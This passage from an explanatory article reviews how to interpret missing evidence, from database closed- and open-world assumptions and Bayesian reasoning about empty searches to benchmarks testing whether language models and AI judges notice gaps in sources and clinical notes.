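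One of the mistakes resembles the problem with gene G. A sentence mentioned research into circulating DNA as a way to identify cancers, and the Decider reported that DNA was associated with cancer. The rule here is to reject a relation if the two names merely occur near a suitable verb. The Decider could make the same mistake with a sentence about research into G as a possible test for D.

The next table shows the Verifier's effect on two datasets. SemRepGS covers many kinds of biomedical relation, and DDI covers interactions between drugs. Precision is the share of reported relations that are correct, and recall is the share of real relations that the system finds. The DDI figures are averages over all categories, including "no relation".

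| Dataset | Precision without the Verifier | Precision with it | Recall without the Verifier | Recall with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemRepGS | 54.1% | 57.6% | 85.3% | 81.6% |
| DDI | 60.9% | 66.8% | 81.4% | 79.1% |

For every 100 real relations in SemRepGS, the Decider found about 85 and also reported about 72 wrong ones. After the Verifier checked them, about 82 correct and 60 wrong relations remained, so it removed several wrong relations for each correct one it lost. This is a modest improvement, and the Verifier can't recover relations that the Decider missed.

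On DDI, giving the Decider labelled examples of similar sentences raised overall accuracy from 76.9% to 84.1%. Adding the Verifier then raised it to 88.1%, a smaller gain.

In the researchers' test on SemRepGS, a more capable verifier was more useful than one from another company, even though a model from another company could make different mistakes. They tried combinations of GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-32B, and GPT-5 mini in both roles did best.

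The models may have seen the test datasets during training, so the researchers also ran the whole system on 100 articles from 2026. It reported relations for 824 of 3,890 candidate pairs. One of the researchers checked 500 of these by hand and found that 31% were wrong, even though they had passed the system's verification. This test didn't measure how many real relations the system missed.

### What retrieval leaves unsolved

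Search can give a model facts it never learned or didn't retain. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% on factual questions without search, 73.2% on a test with search, and 62.1% on a test of answering from a supplied document. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%, 83.8% and 69.0% on the same three tests. The tests use different questions, so the differences don't measure the effect of search precisely. But the supplied-document scores show that models still make mistakes when they are given the source.

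Obscure facts remain difficult for models. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some real but little known and others invented. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented, and gave more false answers when it was real. The researchers suspect that the training text contains enough about a real item to prompt a guess, but not enough for a correct answer. The same problem could occur with a gene that appears in only a few papers, and there would be few documents for a search to find.

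A source can pass both tests and still be wrong, so the checker has to look for later and larger studies even after finding support.

Curated databases avoid some of the problems of reading papers, but they often have no entry for the pair in question. When *ANCHOR-RE* looked up its SemRepGS pairs in a large collection of medical vocabularies, only 7.16% had a direct relation. The extra information improved the results slightly for those pairs and made little difference for the rest. The model also seemed to find misleading entries about a pair harder to ignore than irrelevant ones. When a lookup finds no direct relation, what a researcher can conclude depends on how likely the database was to list a real association.

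## What finding no evidence does and does not show

Suppose a researcher looks up gene G in a database of genetic associations and finds no entry linking it to disease D. Either G and D are unrelated, or the database is missing an entry. Database designers faced this problem long before language models existed, because a program that answers questions from stored facts needs a rule for questions those facts don't answer.

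### Two ways to read a missing entry

*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) describes two rules for interpreting a missing entry: the closed-world assumption, under which whatever is not in the record is false, and the open-world assumption, under which it is unknown. An airline's database lists all flights and the cities they connect, so if it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, one can reasonably conclude that there is no such connection.

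Another of Reiter's examples has four teachers and three students. The database records four facts about who teaches whom, and two of the teachers have an entry for student B. If someone asks who does not teach B, the closed-world answer is the other two teachers. The open-world answer is nobody, because those two teachers' entries for B could be missing. To give the closed-world answer under the open-world assumption, the database would also have to store the eight negative facts. For the 20 million gene-disease pairs in the earlier example, almost all the stored facts would be negative.

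Leaving out the negatives saves this space, but Reiter points out that doing so assumes complete knowledge of the subject. If nobody knows whether a certain teacher has a certain student, the missing entry still counts as a "no".

The closed-world assumption can contradict the record. For example, a genetic study may link D to a stretch of DNA that contains genes G and H without showing which one is responsible. The record then includes the statement that G or H is associated with D. Neither gene has an entry of its own, so both associations are false under the assumption, although the record implies that at least one is true. Reiter shows that this can't happen in a consistent database if no statement leaves open which of several positive facts is true.

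*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) gives a related rule for programs that derive facts from other facts. A program may conclude that a claim is false if every possible proof of it fails. Clark justifies this by treating the stored rules as complete definitions. For example, given the rule that an association is established if two large studies report it, the program treats "if" as "if and only if", so an association reported by only one large study is not established. But the program has to try every proof. If it runs out of time first, it can't conclude anything, and neither can a researcher whose database query timed out.

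### Records that are complete in part

Large public databases such as Wikidata rarely suit either the closed-world assumption, which treats missing statements as false, or the open-world assumption, which treats them as unknown. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a record about Marie Curie that gives only her Polish citizenship. Under the closed-world assumption, the record correctly implies that she was not Australian but wrongly implies that she was not French. Under the open-world assumption, the record can't rule out either citizenship, because it stores only positive facts.

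One solution is to state which parts of the record are complete. Someone who has checked the list of people Curie advised can mark it as complete. We can then conclude that she did not advise Louis de Broglie, because he is not on the list. We still cannot rule out a citizenship that the record omits, because no one has marked her list of citizenships as complete. Knowing the correct number of entries also helps. If Curie won 37 awards and the record lists only two, about 5% of them, a search for one of her awards will probably fail even though she won it.

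Some databases rely on the partial completeness assumption, which is that if a record lists at least one value for a property, it lists them all. This works for birthplaces, because everyone has only one, and Razniewski and colleagues report that it often holds for other properties too. It fails for Curie's citizenships, and it could also fail for gene G if a curator entered only the best-known disease.

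A database can lack a true association because its sources don't mention it, its builders don't have access to the paper that does, or the extraction software missed it. The best software in the survey found only 75% of the relations in a standard test. Curators also have limited time, which matters most for obscure subjects. People with long Wikipedia pages usually have complete entries for properties such as awards. The same may be true of famous genes, though the survey didn't test them.

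A researcher can estimate how complete a database is by comparing it with an independent sample. Biologists count fish in a similar way. If they mark and release seven fish, and 40% of the next day's catch have marks, then the seven are about 40% of the population, which is about 17 fish. Likewise, if a gene database contains 30 of 50 real associations from an independent source, its sensitivity is about 60%. This estimate is too high if both sources favour the same well-studied genes.

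### When a record justifies a "no"

A complete record may still not cover the question. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) give an example they devised to test language models. Someone asks whether any paper at a conference, MLConf 2024, has a title containing "calibrated retrieval". The question covers all the conference's tracks. In each of three cases, the model sees the same list of titles, none of which contains the phrase.

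| Where the titles come from | Is the list complete? | Does it cover all tracks? | Justified answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 results of a keyword search | No | No, it is only a selection | Unknown |
| Official index of the whole conference | Yes | Yes | No |
| Official index of the main track | Yes, for the main track | No | Unknown |

When a search finds nothing, answering "no" is justified only if the evidence is complete for its own scope and that scope covers the whole question. Answering "no" when either condition fails is called over-closure. The opposite mistake is to answer "unknown" when both conditions hold.

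Both indexes are official, so that label is not enough to decide this. For gene G, a mismatch between what a source covers and what the claim is about may be harder to notice. A complete catalogue of studies up to 2020 doesn't cover a study from 2024, and a complete analysis of European patients doesn't rule out an association in other populations. A study of common variants may also miss the effect of a rare one.

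The rule also depends on what the question asks. A complete index of papers can show that nobody has published an association between G and D, but not that no association exists. The index can settle the conference question because that question is about the index's own contents. The gene question is about people's biology, which no catalogue of papers records completely.

### The probability after an empty search

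A search that finds no evidence may make a claim less likely even if it can't justify a definite "no". Let π be the probability of the claim before the search, and let s be the search's sensitivity, the chance that it finds evidence if the claim is true. Assume for now that the search never finds evidence for a false claim.

An empty search then has two possible explanations. The claim may be true and the search missed it, which has a probability of π(1 − s), or the claim may be false, which has a probability of 1 − π. The probability that the claim is true is the first number's share of the total:

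p(true | nothing found) = π(1 − s) ÷ (π(1 − s) + 1 − π)

Suppose there are 1,000 claims, each with a 30% chance of being true, so about 300 are true and 700 are false. A search with a sensitivity of 0.9 finds evidence for 270 of the true claims and none of the false ones. The other 30 true claims are among the 730 without evidence, so a claim for which the search finds nothing has a 4% chance of being true. With a sensitivity of 0.2, the search finds evidence for only 60 claims. Of the 940 without evidence, 240 are true, so the chance is 26%.

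| Sensitivity of the search | If π = 5% | If π = 30% | If π = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 4.0% | 26% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 18% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 4% | 29% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The closed-world assumption corresponds to the bottom row, where the search would certainly have found a true claim. The open-world assumption gives no probabilities, so no row matches it exactly, but the top row is closest because an empty search there leaves the claim's probability unchanged. Most real searches fall in between. The last column shows that a claim can remain fairly probable even after a good search finds nothing. If a researcher has strong reasons to believe a claim, it still has a 29% chance of being true after an empty search with a sensitivity of 0.9.

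An empty search is less informative if the search sometimes finds apparent evidence for false claims. If it does so with probability f and has sensitivity s, an empty result multiplies the odds that a claim is true by (1 − s)/(1 − f). Suppose the search with a sensitivity of 0.9 also finds apparent evidence for half of the false claims. It then finds nothing for 30 true claims and 350 false ones, so 8% of the claims with empty results are true, rather than 4%. If the search finds evidence equally often for true and false claims, an empty result doesn't help tell them apart.

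### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

Under the formula, an empty search lowers the probability of the claim whenever s is greater than f. This conflicts with the literal meaning of the maxim "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence," a common objection to drawing conclusions from an empty search.

If finding evidence would support a claim, then searching and finding none must count against it, at least a little. For example, if a claim has a 30% probability of being true, and a search would find evidence for 20% of true claims and no false ones, the search has a 6% chance of finding evidence and a 94% chance of finding nothing. Finding evidence would raise the probability to 100%. The average of the probabilities after each outcome, weighted by the chance of that outcome, must equal the original 30%, so finding nothing must lower the probability, in this case to about 25.5%.

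In a 2009 article, the philosopher Elliott Sober examined the maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. He measured the strength of evidence with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. His main example is a fossil with features midway between those of two living species. Finding one would support the hypothesis that the species share an ancestor, so failing to find one must count against the hypothesis.

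How strongly a failed search counts against a hypothesis depends on how likely the search was to find something if the hypothesis were true. Suppose there was a 1% chance of finding an intermediate fossil if two species share an ancestor and no chance if they don't. The probability of finding nothing is then 99% if they share an ancestor and 100% if they don't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.99. This is evidence against a shared ancestor, but it is almost negligible. If nobody has dug for fossils, the ratio is exactly 1, and the lack of a fossil is no evidence at all. The maxim "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore a reasonable warning when a search was weak or never took place, but it is wrong when the search was thorough.

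In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer argues that missing evidence can count even when scientists would not strongly expect to find any. Geologists who study the distant past seldom have that strong expectation, but they still use missing evidence in their arguments. Brewer defends this practice because it leads them to investigate related hypotheses, such as ones about why the evidence might not have survived.

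This is a good reason to follow up an empty search, but it doesn't make the search stronger evidence. A researcher who finds nothing about G and D might next ask whether any study measured G in patients with D. The answer could be valuable even if the first search barely changed the probability.

### Studies too small to find an effect

Even when researchers have tested a claim, finding no effect may mean little. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) criticise calling a clinical trial "negative" when its result is not statistically significant. Failing to show a difference, as such trials usually do, does not show that there is none.

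One of their examples is a trial that compared octreotide, a drug, with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, in patients with bleeding from swollen veins. The trial had 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. If the treatments differed enough to matter to patients, the trial had only a 5% chance of a statistically significant result. The trial report nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

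A study's power is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size, which is s in the formula. The usual threshold for significance gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect, so f is 0.05. In the octreotide trial, s was also about 0.05. A result that wasn't significant was almost as likely if the difference existed as if it didn't, so it was practically no evidence about a difference of that size.

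Null results from larger studies are more informative. *Replication of null results* notes that a study with 80% power misses a real effect of the assumed size 20% of the time. If the effect had a 50% chance of existing before the study, a non-significant result lowers this to 17%. But power depends on the assumed effect size. A study with 80% power to detect a doubling of the risk of disease D may easily miss a 10% increase.

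Counting how many studies found a significant effect can give the wrong answer. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots, mostly streptokinase, given to patients after a heart attack. Only five trials found a significant effect, but combining all 24 showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%, a highly significant result. Someone who counted the other 19 trials as evidence against the drugs would have rejected an effective treatment. Altman and Bland say that the nonsignificant results delayed recognition of streptokinase's value.

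Altman and Bland recommend that someone who hears "there is no evidence that A causes B" first ask whether there are any data. If there are, the size of the association and its confidence interval are more useful than the statement that there is no evidence. Suppose one study's confidence interval for the change in risk of D from variants of gene G is −3% to +3%, while another's is −40% to +70%. Both papers may report "no significant association", but only the first provides good evidence against an important effect.

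Null results in leading journals also differ in strength. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* examined all 207 original articles from 2015 in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of these, 21.7% reported a null result for at least one main outcome. The researchers reanalysed 43 such results with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are with and without an effect. On average, the evidence for no effect was strong, but it varied widely and was generally stronger in larger studies.

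### Results that nobody published

A null result can count against a claim only if someone can find it. Researchers may not write up a study that found nothing, and journals may prefer studies with positive results. Because of this publication bias, when no paper mentions an association between gene G and disease D, the reader can't tell whether nobody tested the pair or someone tested it and found no association.

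Suppose that 300 of 1,000 gene-disease pairs are associated, and that researchers have tested 150 of these and 350 of the 700 unassociated pairs. Their studies have 80% power and no false positives. They publish every positive result and no null results, so 120 associations appear in the literature. The other 880 pairs fall into two groups.

| Pairs that no paper mentions | Associated | Not associated | Share associated |
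|---|---|---|---|
| Tested without finding an association | 30 | 350 | 8% |
| Never tested | 150 | 350 | 30% |
| Both groups together | 180 | 700 | 20% |

A reader who finds nothing about a pair can only give it a probability of 20%. If researchers had published their null results, the reader would know whether to give it 8% or 30%.

The example also shows why a good search engine can't make up for gaps in research. Even a search that finds every paper has a sensitivity to true associations of only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, because half of the associations were never tested and the studies missed a fifth of the rest. A search that misses papers has even lower sensitivity. A study that tests every gene at once and publishes all its results is more helpful. If G is not among its significant results, the reader knows that the study tested G and can look up the estimate.

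Publication bias also makes it more likely that a search will find evidence for a false claim. Suppose 20 laboratories independently test for an association between two unrelated variables, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one finds an association is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If that happens and journals publish only positive results, the literature will contain evidence for the false claim and none against it.

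### When a model says that there is no record

A language model without a search tool may reply, "There is no record of an association between G and D." The model generates this sentence without checking any records, although it reads like the result of a search that found nothing. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku said it could find no definitive record of Michael Batkin, the reply came from the model's internal features for unfamiliar names, not from a search.

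The completeness rule can't justify a "no" from a language model. A conference index has a stated scope, but users rarely know which papers a commercial model's training text contains. Even a complete list of those papers wouldn't be enough, because the model doesn't retain everything in them. Clark's rule doesn't apply either, since the model has no list of stored facts and no procedure that tries every possible proof.

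A "no record" reply can still be evidence if the model gives it more often for false claims than for true ones. A researcher has to measure this, because the reply doesn't show how often the model misses real associations. Suppose the model says "no record" for 60 of 100 pairs that large studies found to be unrelated, 2 of 100 well-known associations, and 55 of 100 associations that appear in only one or two papers.

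If a claim has a 30% chance of being true and would be well known if true, a reply of "no record" lowers that chance to about 1%. If a true association would appear in only one or two papers, the same reply lowers the chance to 28%. These numbers are invented, but a model's sensitivity is likely to be lowest for rare facts, as Huang and colleagues' results for little-studied genes suggest. Researchers also need the most help with obscure associations.

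A model's reply that it has no record of an event is stronger evidence against the event when the model would have been more likely to report it if it had happened. Suppose someone vaguely remembers that a famous actor died in 2019 and puts the chance at 50%. Thousands of articles would have reported the death, and later biographies would have repeated it. If a model has a 99% chance of reporting such a death when it happened and never reports one that didn't, a reply that it has no record of the death lowers the probability to about 1%. The reply is evidence even though the model didn't search for anything, because training on those texts would very probably have left a trace of the death in the model.

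A model's failure to recall an event counts as evidence against it only if the event, had it occurred, would have been well before the training data ended and many texts would have reported it under a name the model would recognise. A death last week or a fire in a small town may leave no trace in the model.

If a model has no record of a link between gene G and a disease, that is better evidence against a large effect than against any association at all. If common variants of G tripled the risk of a common disease, large studies would probably have found the effect, and many reviews and textbooks would mention it. A 5% increase in risk, or an effect on a rare disease, could easily be real even if the model has no record of it.

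## How well models judge missing information

Suppose a researcher gives a model a list of genes from a source on disease D and asks whether the source links gene G to D. G is not on the list. The model should answer "no" only if the list is complete and covers everything the question asks about. Otherwise, it should answer "unknown". It therefore has to judge what the source covers as well as read it.

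Min and colleagues, who devised the example about paper titles at MLConf 2024, also built CROWN-QA, a larger test of this judgement. Its main part has 2,500 pairs of invented examples about student records, grant eligibility, reasons not to give a patient a drug, legal rules and catalogues. The two examples in a pair have the same question and facts, which never include the item asked about, and differ only in how they describe what the source covers.

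In one pair, the model must judge whether a conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title, given three other titles. The correct answer is "no" in the version that attributes those titles to the "master index" of the proceedings, and "unknown" in the version that attributes them to the "highlights digest".

The over-closure rate is the share of "unknown" cases in which the model answers "no". The under-closure rate is the share of "no" cases in which it answers "unknown". A model that always answers "no" has an over-closure rate of 100% and an under-closure rate of 0%. These rates are reversed for a model that always answers "unknown". Neither model would get both answers right in any pair.

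The next table shows the results with a plain prompt, where models had to judge whether the absence justified a negative answer without being told when it does.

| Model | Over-closure | Under-closure | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 22% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 12% | 48% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76% | 1% | 23% |

All three models said "no" too readily, and Gemma said it almost every time. But the researchers didn't test any of the most capable models available. They ran Qwen and Gemma on a single graphics card, and Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models. The rates for larger models could be much lower.

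### Stated and implied coverage

The models' accuracy depended heavily on how the text described the source. Half of the pairs compare a complete source with a partial one, and they convey coverage in four ways. The table gives the share of these pairs for which the model got both answers right when the prompt explained the completeness rule and asked it to reason step by step.

| How the text conveys coverage | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
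|---|---|---|---|
| States it, as in "this is the complete list" | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| Paraphrases it, as in "the official registry of all X" | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Implies it by the type of source, as in "master index" or "highlights digest" | 9% | 15% | 6% |
| Mentions a complete source that doesn't make the displayed list complete | 33% | 76% | 62% |

When the text only implied how much a source covered, nearly all the models' errors came from treating partial sources as complete. Across the four main prompts, the models correctly answered "no" for 82% to 100% of the complete sources, but correctly answered "unknown" for only 0% to 28% of the partial ones. For example, they treated an "activity feed" or a "briefing summary" much like a full register.

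Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous text. "The master index lists these paper titles" doesn't strictly mean that the model was given all of them. Min and colleagues took the correct answers from the settings that generated each example, and report no human scores for comparison. Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for the errors on "highlights digest", because that name clearly implies a selection. The models still gave the correct answer only 0% to 32% of the time in that case.

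In the other half of the pairs, the source is complete but covers something narrower than the question, such as only the main track of a conference. The models did better on these pairs. With the plain prompt, Haiku got both answers right in 69% of them, compared with 26% of the pairs with a partial source.

### What different prompts change

Min and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the errors. Each cell in the next table gives the over-closure rate, then the under-closure rate.

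| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37%, 22% | 41%, 12% | 76%, 1% |
| Explains the rule | 27%, 13% | 13%, 20% | 45%, 5% |
| Explains the rule and asks for reasoning | 28%, 4% | 12%, 8% | 25%, 5% |
| Explains the rule and says to answer "unknown" if unsure | 13%, 31% | 12%, 22% | 31%, 7% |
| Explains the rule and has the model review its answer | 9%, 42% | 17%, 13% | 52%, 2% |
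| Asks for a description of the scope of the question and the source | 20%, 14% | 13%, 11% | 56%, 2% |

Many of these changes reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Instructing Qwen to review its own answer cut over-closure from 27% to 9% but raised under-closure from 13% to 42%. The same instruction made Gemma output "no" more often.

The researchers conclude that prompts mostly redistribute errors. This seems slightly too pessimistic, because a prompt that explained the rule and asked for reasoning raised the share of correct pairs for every model: from 43% to 68% for Qwen, from 48% to 80% for Haiku and from 23% to 71% for Gemma. But this prompt barely helped when coverage was only implied. In those pairs, Qwen's share fell from 13% to 9%, while Haiku's rose from 9% to 15% and Gemma's from 0% to 6%.

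With the last prompt in the table, the model has to state what the question covers, what the evidence covers and how completely, and whether the evidence covers the whole question. For each wrong verdict, a script identified the earliest mistake in these statements. In 50% of Qwen's errors, 45% of Haiku's and 72% of Gemma's, the model described the question adequately but then misdescribed the evidence. Such cases make up about 60% of the 2,902 errors. The descriptions are part of the models' output, so they may not reflect the computation that produced the verdict.

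### The same test on real documents

CROWN-QA also has 533 sets based on real conference proceedings and drug labels, each with one question and three versions of the evidence. One question asks whether the Warnings and Precautions section of a label for atropine contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model sees the whole section, a single subsection about blood pressure, or the label's Highlights, which state that they leave out some information. The phrase appears in none of them, but only the whole section justifies a "no", because the other two versions are incomplete.

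With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, all three models gave the correct answer on the drug labels at least 95% of the time for the whole section, 100% of the time for the subsection and at least 85% of the time for the Highlights.

For the proceedings, the partial version was a selection of titles from two collections, with no explicit statement that it was incomplete. Under the same prompt, Qwen correctly answered "unknown" for 67% of these selections, Haiku for 28% and Gemma for 3%. When they saw the full index of only one collection, all three answered correctly at least 94% of the time.

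The models again did worse when the limits of the evidence were implicit, although labels and proceedings also differ in other ways. Models sometimes failed even when the document stated those limits. Haiku got only 19% of the Highlights cases right with the plain prompt and 20% when the prompt explained the rule without asking for reasoning. Results also varied by prompt. When the prompt gave only the rule, Qwen answered "unknown" to every question about proceedings, including those where the index was complete. When it had to describe the two scopes, it got at least 92% right for every version.

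### Finding lines that someone removed

In CROWN-QA, the question names the missing item. A researcher may also want to find omissions that nobody has named, such as results left out of a summary. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple form of this task by giving models a document and a copy with some lines removed, then asking which lines were missing.

The benchmark has 4,302 tasks with poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. About 10% of the lines or numbers are missing, and the two versions together average about 5,000 tokens, which is short for a modern model. The score is F1, which combines the precision P and the recall R of the lines that the model reports as missing:

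F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

A model that copied the whole original would have 100% recall but only 10% precision, for an F1 of 18%.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% | 42.0% |
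| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9% | 21.9% | 17.3% | 14.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest averages of the 14 models tested, and no model scored above 40% on the code. Reasoning raised Gemini's average by 7.6 points and Claude's by 2.7, but it used about 8,000 extra tokens per task. Models with reasoning often wrote several times as much text as the original document contained, and Fu and colleagues suspect they were reconstructing the document to compare it with the copy.

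These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In mid-2026, the AbsenceBench website still listed Gemini 2.5 Flash first, with the same 71.2%. Newer models may do much better, but the leaderboard doesn't show whether they do.

Models did worse when fewer lines were missing. The researchers suggest that removing many lines often takes out several in a row, which a model can copy as one continuous passage, while scattered single omissions keep interrupting the copying. If the same applies to a literature summary, a model would find one missing study harder to notice than a missing section.

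### Whether attention can find a gap

Fu and colleagues also reversed the task for three models by inserting lines instead of removing them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick found the added lines with an F1 of at least 99% in poems and between 86% and 97% in code. On average, they scored 56.9 percentage points lower when they had to find removed lines.

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between additions and omissions. The inserted lines were about Harry Potter, and the prompt included this information, so a model could spot them in a poem or a piece of code without consulting the original. It had to compare the two versions to find a removed line.

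The researchers attribute models' difficulty in noticing deleted lines to how attention works. Each position in the text has a vector called a key, and attention retrieves information from the positions whose keys best match a query. A deleted line has no keys in the edited copy, so attention has nothing to match at the gap.

To test this idea, they marked each removal with "<missing line>". The average F1 rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. A row of ten underscores also helped, though less.

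The improvement fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. A marker shows how many lines are missing and where, which would make the task easier for any reader, including one that doesn't use attention. The original document is in the same prompt, so the missing line still has keys there. And GPT-4.1-mini still did poorly even when every gap was marked, so other difficulties must contribute. Fu and colleagues call their evidence initial and claim only that having nothing to attend to is at least part of the problem.

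In practice, nobody can insert such markers without already knowing what is missing, so a checker needs another way to give the model something to look for.

### Omissions in clinical notes

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can find omissions that matter in practice. Some doctors use AI scribes, programs that turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. Companies often have a second model, called a judge, compare the note with the transcript.

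The researchers needed to know exactly what was missing from each note, so they first extracted the facts from each transcript and used them to complete the reference note. Then they made flawed copies, each with a single error. This produced 500 pairs of an intact and a flawed note. The error is an omission in 298 pairs and an added or altered statement in the other 202. The main evaluation used 495 of the pairs.

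Removing a fact was difficult because about a third of the facts in the intact notes appeared in more than one place. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 of 126 attempts passed a check by other models. The benchmark therefore also includes notes that still contain a fragment or a full restatement of the removed fact.

The researchers tested eight simple judges, which varied in three ways: whether the prompt asked only about accuracy or also about completeness, whether the judge gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score, and whether it was asked once or eight times. Their first measure was the chance that a judge rates a flawed note below the intact version. Ties count as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on notes with added or altered statements, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on notes with omissions.

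A user normally has only one note and no intact version to compare it with. The judge that did best on pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the intact ones, a difference that could be chance. Some yes-or-no judges flagged over 40% of the notes with an omission, but also about 32% of the intact ones.

### Remedies that failed and one that helped

Asking about completeness, using a score and repeating the question each slightly improved the ranking of pairs, but none produced a judge that could reliably flag omissions in single notes without many false alarms. For a judge already in commercial use, adding an explicit instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13% to 26%, but the judge still flagged 12% of intact notes. GEPA, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better, produced no gains that held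 up on new notes.

Detection improved when the researchers replaced the open question "Is anything missing?" with a list of specific questions. Their system works in four steps:

1. A model extracts the clinically important facts from the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes facts that are unsupported or duplicated and grades how important the rest are. About 38 remain for a typical note.
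3. The judge decides for each fact whether the note contains it.
4. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

A judge can follow much the same procedure with a single prompt. GEPA produced a prompt instructing the judge to list the facts in the transcript and check each one, but the judge had no room to write out its reasoning. When the researchers reran the prompt with room for reasoning, the judge caught more omissions than any other method that flagged at most 10% of intact notes.

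| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no judge, asked eight times about accuracy and completeness | 42.3% | 32.1% | $0.035 |
| List of facts with a separate verdict on each | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| One prompt that lists and checks the facts, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

The more expensive system also names the missing fact, while the single prompt returns only a score.

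Even these methods miss most omissions, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a note is complete. If 30% of notes have an omission of the kind tested, a flag from the list-based system raises the chance of an omission to about 80%, but the absence of a flag lowers it only to about 25%.

Judging each fact separately seems to matter more than listing the facts. On held-out pairs, a judge that gave one overall score ranked 57% of the omission pairs correctly. Adding the list of facts to its prompt raised this to 63%, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 79%. With both the list and extra room to reason, the single-score judge reached only 70%.

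Averaging the verdicts loses much of the benefit, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the average. With the same verdicts and the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

However, because the fact-listing system looks for missing facts, it is poor at detecting added or altered statements. Its ranking score on pairs with such statements was only 0.66, so a separate accuracy check is still necessary. It also missed all 57 omissions where the note restated the fact elsewhere, and the single prompt caught only 4 of them. A careful reader might not consider some of these notes deficient.

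One concern is that the system resembles the method the researchers used to build the benchmark, since both extract facts from the transcript. A simpler method with different prompts ranked omission pairs about as well, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on one implementation. A physician also agreed with the system's verdict on all ten notes where it differed from that of the best simple judge, but that physician was one of the authors. Fox works at Composo, a company that runs judges of this kind, and no independent clinicians have labelled the benchmark's omissions.

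The exact rates also don't carry over to real notes. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the list-based system flagged 52% of those with a verified omission and 22% of those where reviewers had found no error. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%. With a new threshold, the prompt flagged 32% of the notes with a verified omission, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, so the method can still be useful if someone first tests it on notes like the ones it will check.

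The main results come from one family of GPT models. A Gemini model showed the same difference between omissions and other errors, but one of its simple judges caught about 20% of omissions in single notes, with few false alarms. How much a list helps may therefore depend on the model.

### What a person checking a claim can do

A researcher who wants a model to find gaps in a summary of the evidence on gene G and disease D should first list what a complete summary would contain, such as the largest genetic studies of D, any studies in other populations, and results that use the gene's older names. The model can then check whether the summary includes each item and quote the passage if it does. The list should come from somewhere other than the summary, or it will have the same gaps.

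The results on clinical notes support this approach, but that study did not test it on scientific literature. A transcript also contains everything the note should record, while no single document covers a gene that completely, so the list itself may leave out an important study.

A prompt should state what its source covers. A researcher who pastes in 20 search results can add, "These are the top 20 results of a keyword search. Other relevant papers may exist." For a full results file, the statement might be, "This table contains every gene the study tested, in European patients only." The prompt should also explain when a missing entry justifies a "no" and ask the model to compare the question's scope with the source's.

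Min and colleagues provide fairly direct evidence for this. With the rule and reasoning, even small models got both answers right in at least 95% of pairs when the text stated the coverage, compared with 15% or less when the text only implied it. Without that help, under the plain prompt, the three models got only 4% to 45% of pairs right even when the text stated the coverage. The statement also has to be true, and the model can't verify that from the pasted text. A researcher who already knows the coverage can often apply the rule without asking the model.

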